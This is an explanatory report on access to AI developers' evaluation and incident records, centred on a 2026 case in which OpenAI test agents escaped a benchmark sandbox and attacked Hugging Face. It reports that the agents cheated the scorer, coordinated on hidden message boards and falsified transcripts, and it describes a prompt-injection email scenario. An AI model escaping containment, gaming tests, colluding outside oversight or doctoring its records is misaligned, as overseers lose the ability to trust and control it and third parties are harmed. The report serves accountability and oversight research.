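# Disputes over access to AI safety evaluations and incident records

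## What the records are and who wants them

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, produce a great deal of evidence about how those models behave. They test each model, they log what their systems do in use, and when something goes wrong their staff write reports about it. Most of this evidence stays inside the company. Rival developers, outside researchers, governments and people who have suffered harm ask to see parts of it, and developers often refuse, delay or black out passages. The disagreement became much more concrete in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI technology, and outsiders wanted to read the logs. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser or a coding environment.)

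### Evaluation results, incident records and near misses

An evaluation result is what a test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards found, together with the data behind it. The data matter because a score alone carries little information. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for that score is 74% to 89%, so a model that scores 87 may be no better. To judge the result, a reader also needs to know the test's purpose, how the testers scored it, which model version and settings they used, and what ties they have to the developer. Developers hold the results of their own tests, and outside testers hold theirs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, notes that outside testers typically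 work under confidential contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

An incident record is any log, transcript, report or internal analysis of an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the contents of a complete activity log for an agent as the user's prompts, the developer's standing instructions, any web pages or emails the agent took in, the model's reasoning, its actions, the responses of the tools it used, and the time of each. The developer or the deployer (the business that offers the agent to its own customers) holds much of this. Users have some information that both companies may lack, such as which accounts they let the agent into and how they had set up their browser.

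A transcript is the stored record of one model run, including its actions and, where the developer kept it, the model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought"). Investigators value the reasoning because a plan can appear there before the model acts on it. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent wrote out its strategy for cheating on a coding task by skipping the tests. But the written reasoning does not always match what produced the behaviour, so it is not conclusive evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that most transcripts from the Hugging Face incident were very long, often many millions of tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI had given METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to read them.

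Developers also keep these records for a limited time. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. As a result, there may be no log of some incidents.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In other industries, near misses make up most of the evidence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Nobody knows yet whether AI incidents follow the same pattern. If they do, most of the useful records concern events that had no victim to complain, and often only the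 developer will know they happened.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a travel agency uses an AI agent, built on a frontier developer's model, to handle its email. The agent receives a message that looks like a hotel confirmation but contains hidden instructions to forward recent customers' documents to an outside address. It forwards them, including a scan of one traveller's passport. Six weeks later, somebody takes out a loan in that traveller's name.

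The developer has the transcript, which contains the hidden text, the model's reasoning about it and the command that sent the files. It also has a change log showing that a new version of the model went live that morning. But the transcript identifies the traveller only by a session number, and nothing in it shows that anyone lost money. The agency has the original email, its mail server's log and the settings an employee used to give the agent access to the whole document folder. It cannot see the model's reasoning and does not know about the new version. The traveller has a letter from a lender but does not know that an AI agent was involved.

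It takes both the developer's change log and the agency's settings to determine whether the new version was to blame or whether any version with that much access would have leaked the files. Determining whether this leak or another one led to the loan takes the agency's mail log and the traveller's dates. The traveller will probably complain to the agency, since in a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and the manufacturer only 26%. By the time the complaint reaches the developer, a 30-day retention rule may have deleted the transcript.

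On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face published an account of an attack by AI agents without knowing whose they were, OpenAI's staff found clues in their own logs on July 18 and 19, and the two companies did not speak until about July 20, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

### Who asks for the records

Wei and Heim distinguish two aims that a request for records can serve. One is learning how to prevent a repeat of what happened, and the other is accountability, or holding somebody responsible for it. They find that reporting systems rarely achieve both, since the prospect of a fine discourages people from reporting. Some of the parties who want AI developers' records care mainly about learning, some about accountability, and some about both.

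Rival developers want to know what caused an incident, because their own models may share the flaw. They also have more to gain commercially than other readers from a competitor's internal data. But rivalry does not rule out access, since OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed the safety of each other's systems.

External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or investigate its incidents. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that at the end of 2025 most of them had the same access as ordinary users and depended on developers' goodwill for anything more. A few get much more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. Embedded evaluators are staff of an external evaluator who work inside the developer, with access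 close to an employee's.

Academic researchers usually want records of many incidents, in a form they can publish on. At present they rely heavily on public incident databases, which volunteers and researchers compile largely from news stories and which lack the logs that would show causes. In a neighbouring field, the EU's Digital Services Act gives "vetted researchers", whom a regulator approves, a legal right to non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) requires applicants to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests in the project and commit to publishing the results free of charge.

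Governments request records both as regulators who can punish developers and as technical institutes that test models alongside them. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report certain incidents to the authorities. Affected parties, meaning people or organisations harmed by an incident and anyone acting for them, typically want both an explanation and proof. The public, including journalists, mostly reads what others have agreed to release.

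### The questions in dispute

A developer can compromise on one question about access but not on another, so it helps to consider each question separately. People often argue about "transparency" as if it were all or nothing.

Whether a developer must disclose an event depends on what counts as an incident, and the definitions conflict. Suppose an agent breaks out of its test environment and engineers stop it before it does any damage. Going by the comparison in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the AI Incident Database, a public archive, would probably count the escape because its definition includes near harm. The EU's AI Act would not, because its definition of a "serious incident" requires actual harm. California's law covers four kinds of event, only three of which require actual harm. The escape would fall under the fourth if the model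 had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

*Which dates and which systems?* The European Commission's reporting template has fields for an incident's start date, end date and date of detection but does not define them, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. The end could be the day engineers fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. A narrow window can leave out the run-up to an incident or its aftermath, and OpenAI's choice of window became a main complaint about the Hugging Face investigation. The choice of systems matters too, because a developer runs many models at once, some of them only internally. An outsider who examines the flagship product may reach a correct and reassuring conclusion about it while a riskier internal model goes unexamined.

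Records can be released as raw data or as a summary. A summary is shorter and safer to release, but it reflects its writer's judgement about what mattered. Raw logs contain private information about users, and sometimes details that would help an attacker. Ezell and colleagues would put a redacted log in the incident report and have the developer keep the complete one for investigators who ask. ISED's post makes a similar split for evaluation results, with the least detail for the public, more for trusted bodies such as governments, and the full findings for the developer, including the vulnerabilities it has to fix.

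Editorial control is the power to decide what a report says and whether it is published. Redaction is the narrower power to remove passages before others read a document, and a developer can have it without having editorial control. An outsider who has read everything but may not publish any of it can advise the developer but can't inform the public.

Another question is when the developer should share its records. Another developer whose system has the same flaw needs to know within days, but the cause of a complicated incident may take months to establish. Wei and Heim suggest that after a severe incident the developer send a short early notice and add the findings later. If the parties cannot settle these questions themselves, a mediator, regulator or court may have to.

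### Levels of access

The lowest level of access is a public summary, the developer's own account of what happened, such as the one OpenAI published on the Hugging Face incident. Readers can check such an account for consistency and compare it with any records of their own, but they can seldom determine causes from it. When researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data, the public advisories described the attack but omitted the information needed to explain why the model complied. Statistical offices face the same trade-off between public access and usefulness. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, acknowledges in its guide *Microdata Access* that its public files are so heavily anonymised that they are not very useful for science.

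A redacted report is written from fuller records, and the developer then removes passages from it. Readers can follow the argument where the evidence remains, but they cannot tell whether the missing parts would have undermined it. External evaluators can partly remedy this by publishing a redaction summary statement, stating whether the redactions removed anything important to their conclusions. Readers must still trust the evaluator, who has at least seen what was removed.

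Supervised reading on the developer's premises lets an outsider check the developer's summary against the raw records. However, the outsider has little time and cannot take a copy away. METR's team could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, for a total of six days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The developer also chooses which files the outsider sees.

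An outsider working in a secure environment analyses the data on a system that someone else controls. The EU's rules for vetted researchers require individual logins, a log of who accessed the system, and enough computing power for the project. Eurostat offers its most sensitive files in a "Safe Centre" on its premises or through accredited remote access points, and releases results only after a check that they contain nothing confidential. Secure environments suit questions about frequency, such as whether the transcripts quoted in a report are typical of the thousands it leaves out. They can overlap with supervised reading, as when METR's team also ran software over the logs while in OpenAI's offices.

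A full copy lets the outsider do all of this without a deadline, combine the records with their own, bring in other experts and return to the data years later with better methods. It also carries the greatest risk of a leak. Even a full copy can't show whether a model would do the same thing again, so investigators have to run the same version under the same settings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has also asked to do this and to analyse training data.

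An outsider's level of access also determines which kinds of error they can catch. *Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits on this basis. A few weeks of querying a model, with a limited set of internal documents, can expose glaring gaps in a company's safeguards, but the auditor largely takes the company at its word and would miss deliberate concealment. Months of work with staff interviews, samples of logs and information on past incidents can expose cherry-picked test results. Catching most concealment takes years of access to everything. The paper estimates that the shortest audits would cost very roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and the months-long ones $1 million or more. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that even a company's own auditors can offer only limited assurance if their access falls below a minimum threshold.

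Completeness is the hardest thing to check at any level. An outsider who receives full copies of a thousand transcripts cannot tell from them whether there were a thousand more. To find out, the outsider needs evidence beyond the files the developer handed over, such as an account of the computing power the developer used, to compare with the number of runs in those files.

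## The dispute over OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face incident

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, 2026, it had counted more than 17,000 automated actions by the intruder, according to KQED. On July 21, OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had carried out the attack. The company had been running several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well agents can exploit software vulnerabilities, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test.

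OpenAI named one of the models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, and described another only as more capable and "pre-release". Outsiders could not tell how many models had taken part. KQED cites Bloomberg's count of three, but members of Congress were still asking in August whether there were two models or two versions of one.

### Calls for a fuller account

*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for disclosure as early as July 24. Hugging Face soon published a technical reconstruction from its side. *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (IBTimes UK) reported that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13, including roughly two and a half days of activity inside its systems. Fortune (2026) treated the reconstruction as support for OpenAI's claim that the models had no malicious aim and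 were only trying to pass the test.

A victim's logs show an attacker's actions but not its reasoning. From the logs, Hugging Face's investigators inferred that the agent was looking for the benchmark's reference solutions. METR later read the agents' written reasoning in OpenAI's transcripts and concluded that they seemed to care more about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

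The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) wrote to Congress on July 29. In a July 31 letter posted by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), lawmakers asked OpenAI for a briefing and complained that it had apparently failed to detect the attack in real time. On August 4, state attorneys general sent a joint letter in which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) faulted OpenAI for never confirming that its test environment was actually isolated.

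By then OpenAI had begun to involve outside organisations. In a July 29 update to its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had been working with CrowdStrike, a security company, since the early days of its response, and was now also working with METR and with Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation. METR and Redwood would assess how the models had behaved, and OpenAI would use the assessment in its own technical report.

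### The terms of the investigation

The team consisted of two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and started work in its offices that evening. As METR sets out, the agreement limited them to seven questions:

1. Which models took part in the attack between June 26 and July 13, did OpenAI use them internally or only in tests, and were any of them not intended for production?
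2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did separate copies of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the ExploitGym test contribute to the misbehaviour?

METR had already published a post on what outsiders should investigate after an incident of this kind. The first six questions in the agreement closely match topics in that post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement omits three of the post's topics: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected. The investigators could describe in detail what the agents did, but the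 parties excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

OpenAI set the dates in scope as June 26 to July 13, but almost everything the team read dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI said in an August 6 talk at the Black Hat security conference that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after July 13. The team could not investigate either. A lack of data does not explain the end date, since OpenAI had copied the agents' main message board on July 20, with entries through July 19, and some of the team's files extended past July 13. METR ended its graphs at July 13 because later activity was out of scope.

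METR took no payment, as is its standard policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000. Its team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied it on several occasions, but METR could not retrieve anything directly from OpenAI's systems.

The team also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model" and which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. The team therefore could not test whether the model would repeat the behaviour. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not run the model either. If so, OpenAI was not withholding access that its staff had.

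### From 285 transcripts to about 1,300

The agreement allowed two days on the premises, ending on the evening of July 31. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts for the visit, and later said it had assembled them by searching for signs of the intrusion's steps. A search like that finds agents that visibly attacked something but is more likely to miss agents that planned, recruited others or only read the messages.

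The team raised questions in its first draft about how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited the team back for August 5 and 6. The team noted in its second draft that the data were still incomplete. OpenAI then invited it again for August 15 and 16 and provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple text search for agents that had used the main message board. These overlapped with the earlier set, and the team reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in total, all of which included the models' raw written reasoning.

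The extra time changed the findings. Until the third visit, for example, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE", a term they kept seeing, meant a phase of some joint project. It was an agent's name, and usually referred to the agent that had organised much of the others' work. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, METR would have published an account that misunderstood one of the central participants.

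The larger set also let the team check for missing records. The team drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this, METR estimates that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most of the transcripts lacked small pieces, so the team could read only a bit over 90% of the activity. This is much better evidence than a developer's assurance that it has handed over everything. However, because the check started from messages, it could not detect agents that never posted.

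The team relied on OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted, and saw no sign that they weren't. The copy of the message board held about 20 million entries, and the team worked directly with the 1.2 million that began with the agents' usual prefix. It checked the rest with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that they did not look like deliberate communication. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. The team asked OpenAI for the times of individual actions, but OpenAI replied that it could not feasibly reconstruct them in the time available, so the team estimated them itself.

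Even an investigator with full access would have faced two further problems. The agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts. Every case the team found was a small and obvious test, but it could not rule out subtler ones. There was also far too much to read, so the team gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had carried out the attack. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes did not notice for a while. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied.

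### What OpenAI could redact

METR and Redwood had a guaranteed right to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. Nearly everything in the report was non-public until it was published, so OpenAI could in principle have removed almost all of the findings. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and in response METR corrected errors and changed the drafts' structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

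METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to mark each redaction in the text. In a summary of the redactions at the top of the report, METR states that OpenAI's unmarked redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

That assurance is useful but narrow. It doesn't cover the marked redactions, which may or may not have been important. It also defines importance by the effect on METR's conclusions, which concern only the seven questions. A passage about how OpenAI's managers responded to an alarm, for example, could be very important to the public without affecting those conclusions.

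The most notable marked redaction concerns the main model. METR reports that OpenAI had called it a research model not intended for production, and adds that it was apparently neither a version trained only to be helpful, without the usual safety training, nor one built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. A bracketed note marks where OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the model, citing intellectual property. OpenAI had already changed its description of the model. It called the model "pre-release" on July 21, but by July 28 it was saying that it had never intended to release it. These descriptions are compatible if "pre-release" only meant unreleased, but a reader who wanted to know the model's purpose would look at how OpenAI had trained and used it, which is the subject of the redaction.

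OpenAI also limited how much of the agents' reasoning METR could quote publicly, again for intellectual property reasons. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts, but the public version could include only thirty. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. The limit matters most when a dispute depends on the agents' exact words. For example, METR concluded that when agents wrote about doctoring their transcripts, they were always trying to fool the automated scorer, not a human. Members of Congress described the same conduct as an effort to avoid detection. Readers have only a small number of original passages with which to judge between these descriptions.

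### The two reports of August 26

OpenAI and METR both published on August 26. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered the main admission in OpenAI's technical report, that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's accompanying statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), described the main model as internal-only and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

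METR's report described a much larger incident than had been apparent in July. Roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR also answered the question that OpenAI had added, finding that agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way.

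The reports were published together, but they are only a limited check on each other. OpenAI drew on the team's work in writing its report. METR did not see that report before it came out, and the agreement did not cover confirming its claims. METR's redaction summary statement does not apply to OpenAI's report either. Readers had only OpenAI's account of the warning signs, its response and its plans for reform.

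### What Congress asked for and what it got

On August 10, between the METR team's second and third visits, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 colleagues wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In the letter, which Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) released, they asked OpenAI to publish "the logs regarding the incident" and to answer 23 questions by August 24. They did not specify which logs they meant, so the phrase could cover the transcripts, the message board, OpenAI's security records or all of these. They asked OpenAI either to provide the models' written reasoning or to describe in detail what it contained.

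OpenAI replied on August 31, a week late. It referred the members to its Black Hat talk, its blog post, METR's report, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. Casar (2026) wrote on September 2 that the response was "insufficient" and that OpenAI had not released the logs. He said that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release.

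That is correct about the logs. As for the reasoning, METR's report provided much of the detailed description that the members had said they would accept. The table compares several of the members' requests with what was public when Casar replied. Its last column mostly follows Casar's list of unanswered questions.

| Request | Public by September 2 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The logs | Excerpts in METR's report, including up to thirty raw passages of reasoning | The transcripts and the full message-board data |
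| Which models took part | GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5% of the agents) and the internal research model (about 95%) | Some context on how OpenAI trained and used the internal model |
| The task prompt and scoring incentives | Descriptions in both reports | The original text |
| How often models had reached the internet without permission | An acknowledgement of earlier activity in May and June | A number |
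| Earlier tests that ran with monitoring disconnected, which Reuters had reported | Nothing | A confirmation, denial or description |
| How OpenAI had graded the models under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities | Nothing | The grade, its date and who decided it |
| Whether OpenAI had informed law enforcement or other agencies | No agency named | An answer |
| Whether OpenAI had found every unauthorised action | METR's findings for the dates in scope | The basis for any wider assurance |

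Most of the gaps concern either OpenAI's conduct or events outside the dates in scope, so more transcripts from the week of the attack would not have filled them. OpenAI could state facts such as the number of earlier escapes, or the date a model was graded, in a sentence without disclosing any logs. Casar set a new deadline of September 15 and also asked OpenAI to release its future findings.

Rep. Greg Casar had sent similar demands to Anthropic about its own security lapses. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), his office complained that neither company had released the logs and that Anthropic had failed to answer most of the questions fully. Casar and his colleagues had little leverage over either company. The Next Web pointed out that their letters depended on the companies' willingness to answer, and that the hearings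 they also wanted needed the agreement of a Republican chair.

In a letter dated September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data from only a single week (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026). He asked whether OpenAI had restricted METR's and Redwood's access, why it had provided data from such a limited period, whether it had denied them anything they requested, and whether they had had unrestricted access to the prompt logs for the whole operation. METR had already reported that the formal window was 18 days, that almost all the records came from one week of it, and that the team did not have unrestricted access to OpenAI's systems. It is less clear whether OpenAI refused particular requests, since METR mentions data that OpenAI called infeasible to produce but no flat refusal.

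Blumenthal also asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and every website they had used to coordinate. Researchers had already found nearly 20,000 of their posts on an abandoned German site. He was also worried about future records, because OpenAI had disclosed that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was "less monitorable" than earlier ones. If a model's written reasoning reveals less about what it is doing, an investigator will learn less even from a complete set of transcripts. Blumenthal wanted answers by September 24.

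The same week, Republican Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry. He sent OpenAI 16 questions and a broad request for documents, due on October 1, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its own technical report, which no outside investigator had vouched for. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* also quotes him faulting OpenAI for giving the outside team "limited visibility" into what led up to the attack and what followed it. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

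### Subpoenas, firings and a lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had the legal power to compel OpenAI to provide information. He announced a formal investigation of the incident in August and served the company with an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

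Days later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported that Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but had not said what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. OpenAI denied that the firings had to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement included in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said it remained committed to outside evaluators, whose access Altman had promised on September 12 to expand.

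The public evidence does not show who is right. Either way, the dispute matters for access because METR's team relied on conversations with OpenAI's researchers to understand how the company had built its datasets. Employees who fear for their jobs will be more guarded in such conversations, even if the written terms of access stay the same.

On November 16 California sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. That list includes nothing like the transcripts METR had read. If this account is accurate, METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had invited in, saw far more of the evidence in August than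 the state attorney general had obtained through subpoenas by November.

The lawsuit also includes a figure relevant to one of Casar's and Blumenthal's questions. According to the complaint, OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told the state's investigators that there had been more than 80 during testing. The larger figure is not a count of successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to, and pointed to its technical report and "a separate independent report" that it had commissioned.

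### How independent was it?

METR would accept much of OpenAI's description. It called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigation of such incidents, and there is a good case for that view. OpenAI gave outside investigators access eight days after its admission, while its own staff were still working out what had happened. It provided over a thousand unredacted transcripts with raw reasoning, which few outsiders see. When the investigators found gaps, OpenAI brought them back twice and filled most of the gaps. It also let them publish findings that embarrassed the company. In a reply on September 2, Casar relied on those findings for the number of agents involved and for the falsified records, and concluded from the new reports that the incident was far larger than OpenAI had first suggested.

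Critics of the terms also have a strong case. OpenAI chose the investigators, set the dates, agreed to questions that left out its own conduct, selected the first set of transcripts and could redact the result. The team had no right to return and made its second and third visits at OpenAI's invitation. Later events support the complaint about scope in particular. The agreement excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, and the posts on the German site and the more than 80 incidents that California alleges both bear on that question.

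The two sides' arguments are mostly about different things. METR's report is strong evidence of what the agents did between July 7 and 13, because the team could check OpenAI's data against a second source and published the weaknesses of its own methods. "Independent" fairly describes that part of the work, but not the choice of what to investigate. The report can't support any conclusion about whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or its response was prompt, and OpenAI's critics are right that the company should not cite it as though it did.

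METR also faced pressure because it depends on good working relationships with developers. It wrote that its team was aware, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in after the next serious incident. METR says this affected some of its judgement calls but that it stands by its conclusions. Any evaluator that needs a developer's permission to investigate will face the same pressure, even if the developer never mentions it.

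## Developers' reasons for withholding data

OpenAI cited intellectual property when it removed the passage on how it had trained its internal model. Developers also have reasons to withhold details that would help attackers or people suing the company, that belong to users, or that come from unfinished investigations. In March 2025, Google asked the US government to "avoid overbroad disclosure requirements" like those under consideration in the EU, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*.

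The best argument for letting the developer decide what to withhold is that its staff know what a passage would give away, and outsiders may not. For example, evaluators like to see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, because these make their measurements more precise. But Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that an attacker can use these seemingly harmless numbers to work out undisclosed facts about how the developer built the model. A company can also correct a mistaken decision to withhold a document by releasing it later, but it can't take back a document it has released.

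The developer's staff know which passages would embarrass the company, and readers can't tell whether they removed a passage for that reason or for the stated one. How far to trust the developer's judgement therefore depends on the reason it gives and the record it wants to withhold.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't have it. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company using year-old methods needs nearly three times as much computing power as one using current methods. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture in 2020 but withheld GPT-4's in 2023, citing competition.

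Concern about competitors applies to descriptions of a model's architecture, its training methods and data, and the procedures it uses to generate answers. It can also apply to transcripts, because a rival with enough of a model's written reasoning could train its own model on it. Because this risk depends on quantity, it is a serious objection to publishing 1,300 full transcripts but a weak one to quoting a hundred passages from them.

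The trade secret argument is also weak when applied to findings about how a model behaves. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models, and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated abuse tests. A company that lets a competitor publish such findings can hardly call them trade secrets. However, those models were already available to the public. Rivals would learn something about upcoming releases from results for an unreleased model.

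### Details that would help attackers

Some records would help a reader do harm if the information is hard to find elsewhere and the weakness still exists. Examples are the design of a model's safeguards, working attack code and unfixed flaws. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to set out what companies should record when somebody attacks an AI agent. Its list includes the authentication tokens (digital keys) for each tool the agent used. These help investigators trace who authorised what, but anyone who found a working token in a published report could use it.

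They also describe the risk that an attacker might break into a company purely to trigger its legal duty to report incidents and make it disclose confidential information.

Most of these secrets need protection only for a short time. A company can cancel a token in minutes and usually fix a software flaw in weeks, and after that the details mainly help defenders. Safeguards are an exception, since a developer may use the same kind of filter for years. But developers have the strongest motive to hide a safeguard when it works badly, and a reader who knows nothing about the safeguard can't tell whether the developer is withholding details to protect the public or to protect itself.

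### Users' privacy

People give AI systems private information without agreeing to let strangers read it. Removing names may not be enough to protect them, because a list of the web pages someone visited can identify that person. Privacy law also limits what companies may disclose. Bucknall and colleagues note that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) could be an obstacle to sharing training data, even privately.

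Privacy is a reason to withhold mostly the records of deployed systems. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face, so no customer had written their prompts. Test records may still contain private data, however, if agents break into other people's systems and copy it.

A user's privacy is not a good reason for a developer to withhold records from that user, because the right to privacy belongs to the user. If an agent leaks a traveller's passport, for example, the traveller has no interest in keeping the record of the leak from themselves or their lawyer. Other customers in the same log do need protection, but the developer can usually protect them by removing their entries.

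### Unfinished investigations

Early findings are often wrong. METR's team misunderstood one of the central agents until its third visit to OpenAI. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an incident can also involve many computers whose clocks are out of sync. It may therefore take time to establish even the order of events.

Rumours can spread while experts check an unpublished result. In November 2026 Anthropic privately showed outside cryptographers several papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The papers were based on results from unreleased Claude models. Rumours of a disastrous break spread before Anthropic published the papers on November 30. A group of more than 20 cryptographers then explained that the new attack fell far short of breaking current standards. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption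 Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, wished that everyone had waited patiently for the disclosure. By contrast, Elliot Glazer, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, blamed the panic on Anthropic and everyone else who had kept the papers secret for weeks. Announcing a publication date in advance might have satisfied both.

A developer that needs time to investigate can justify withholding provisional conclusions, but not facts it has already established, such as when it shut a system down. The developer also decides when its own investigation is over, so the delay could go on indefinitely, and evidence can disappear in the meantime. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, under rules that start to apply in December 2027. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may pass before anyone recognises an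 attack that built up slowly. A developer that asks for more time should therefore preserve all the evidence and set a date for disclosure.

### Exposure to lawsuits

Anything a company releases may be used as evidence against it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers may keep training data private partly to defend themselves against copyright claims. As they describe it, this motive gives no one else a reason to let developers keep the data private.

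A better argument for withholding data is that the threat of lawsuits discourages candour. An engineer who expects a plaintiff's lawyer to read an incident analysis will write a more guarded one, and the company will learn less from its mistakes. This is a reason to protect candid internal analyses, but it gives little reason to protect raw logs, which a computer records in the same way whoever may read them. A company that feared lawsuits enough might, however, choose to log less.

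Withholding attack details protects possible victims, and withholding private messages protects users. But withholding an analysis because of lawsuits, even under the better version of that argument, protects the developer from the people it may have harmed. Those people have an unusually good claim to know what happened.

### Can the sensitive part be separated?

These reasons justify withholding at most the sensitive part of a record. To justify withholding the rest, a developer has to argue that nobody can separate the sensitive part from the part that shows the risk. Whether that is true depends on what the reader wants to find out.

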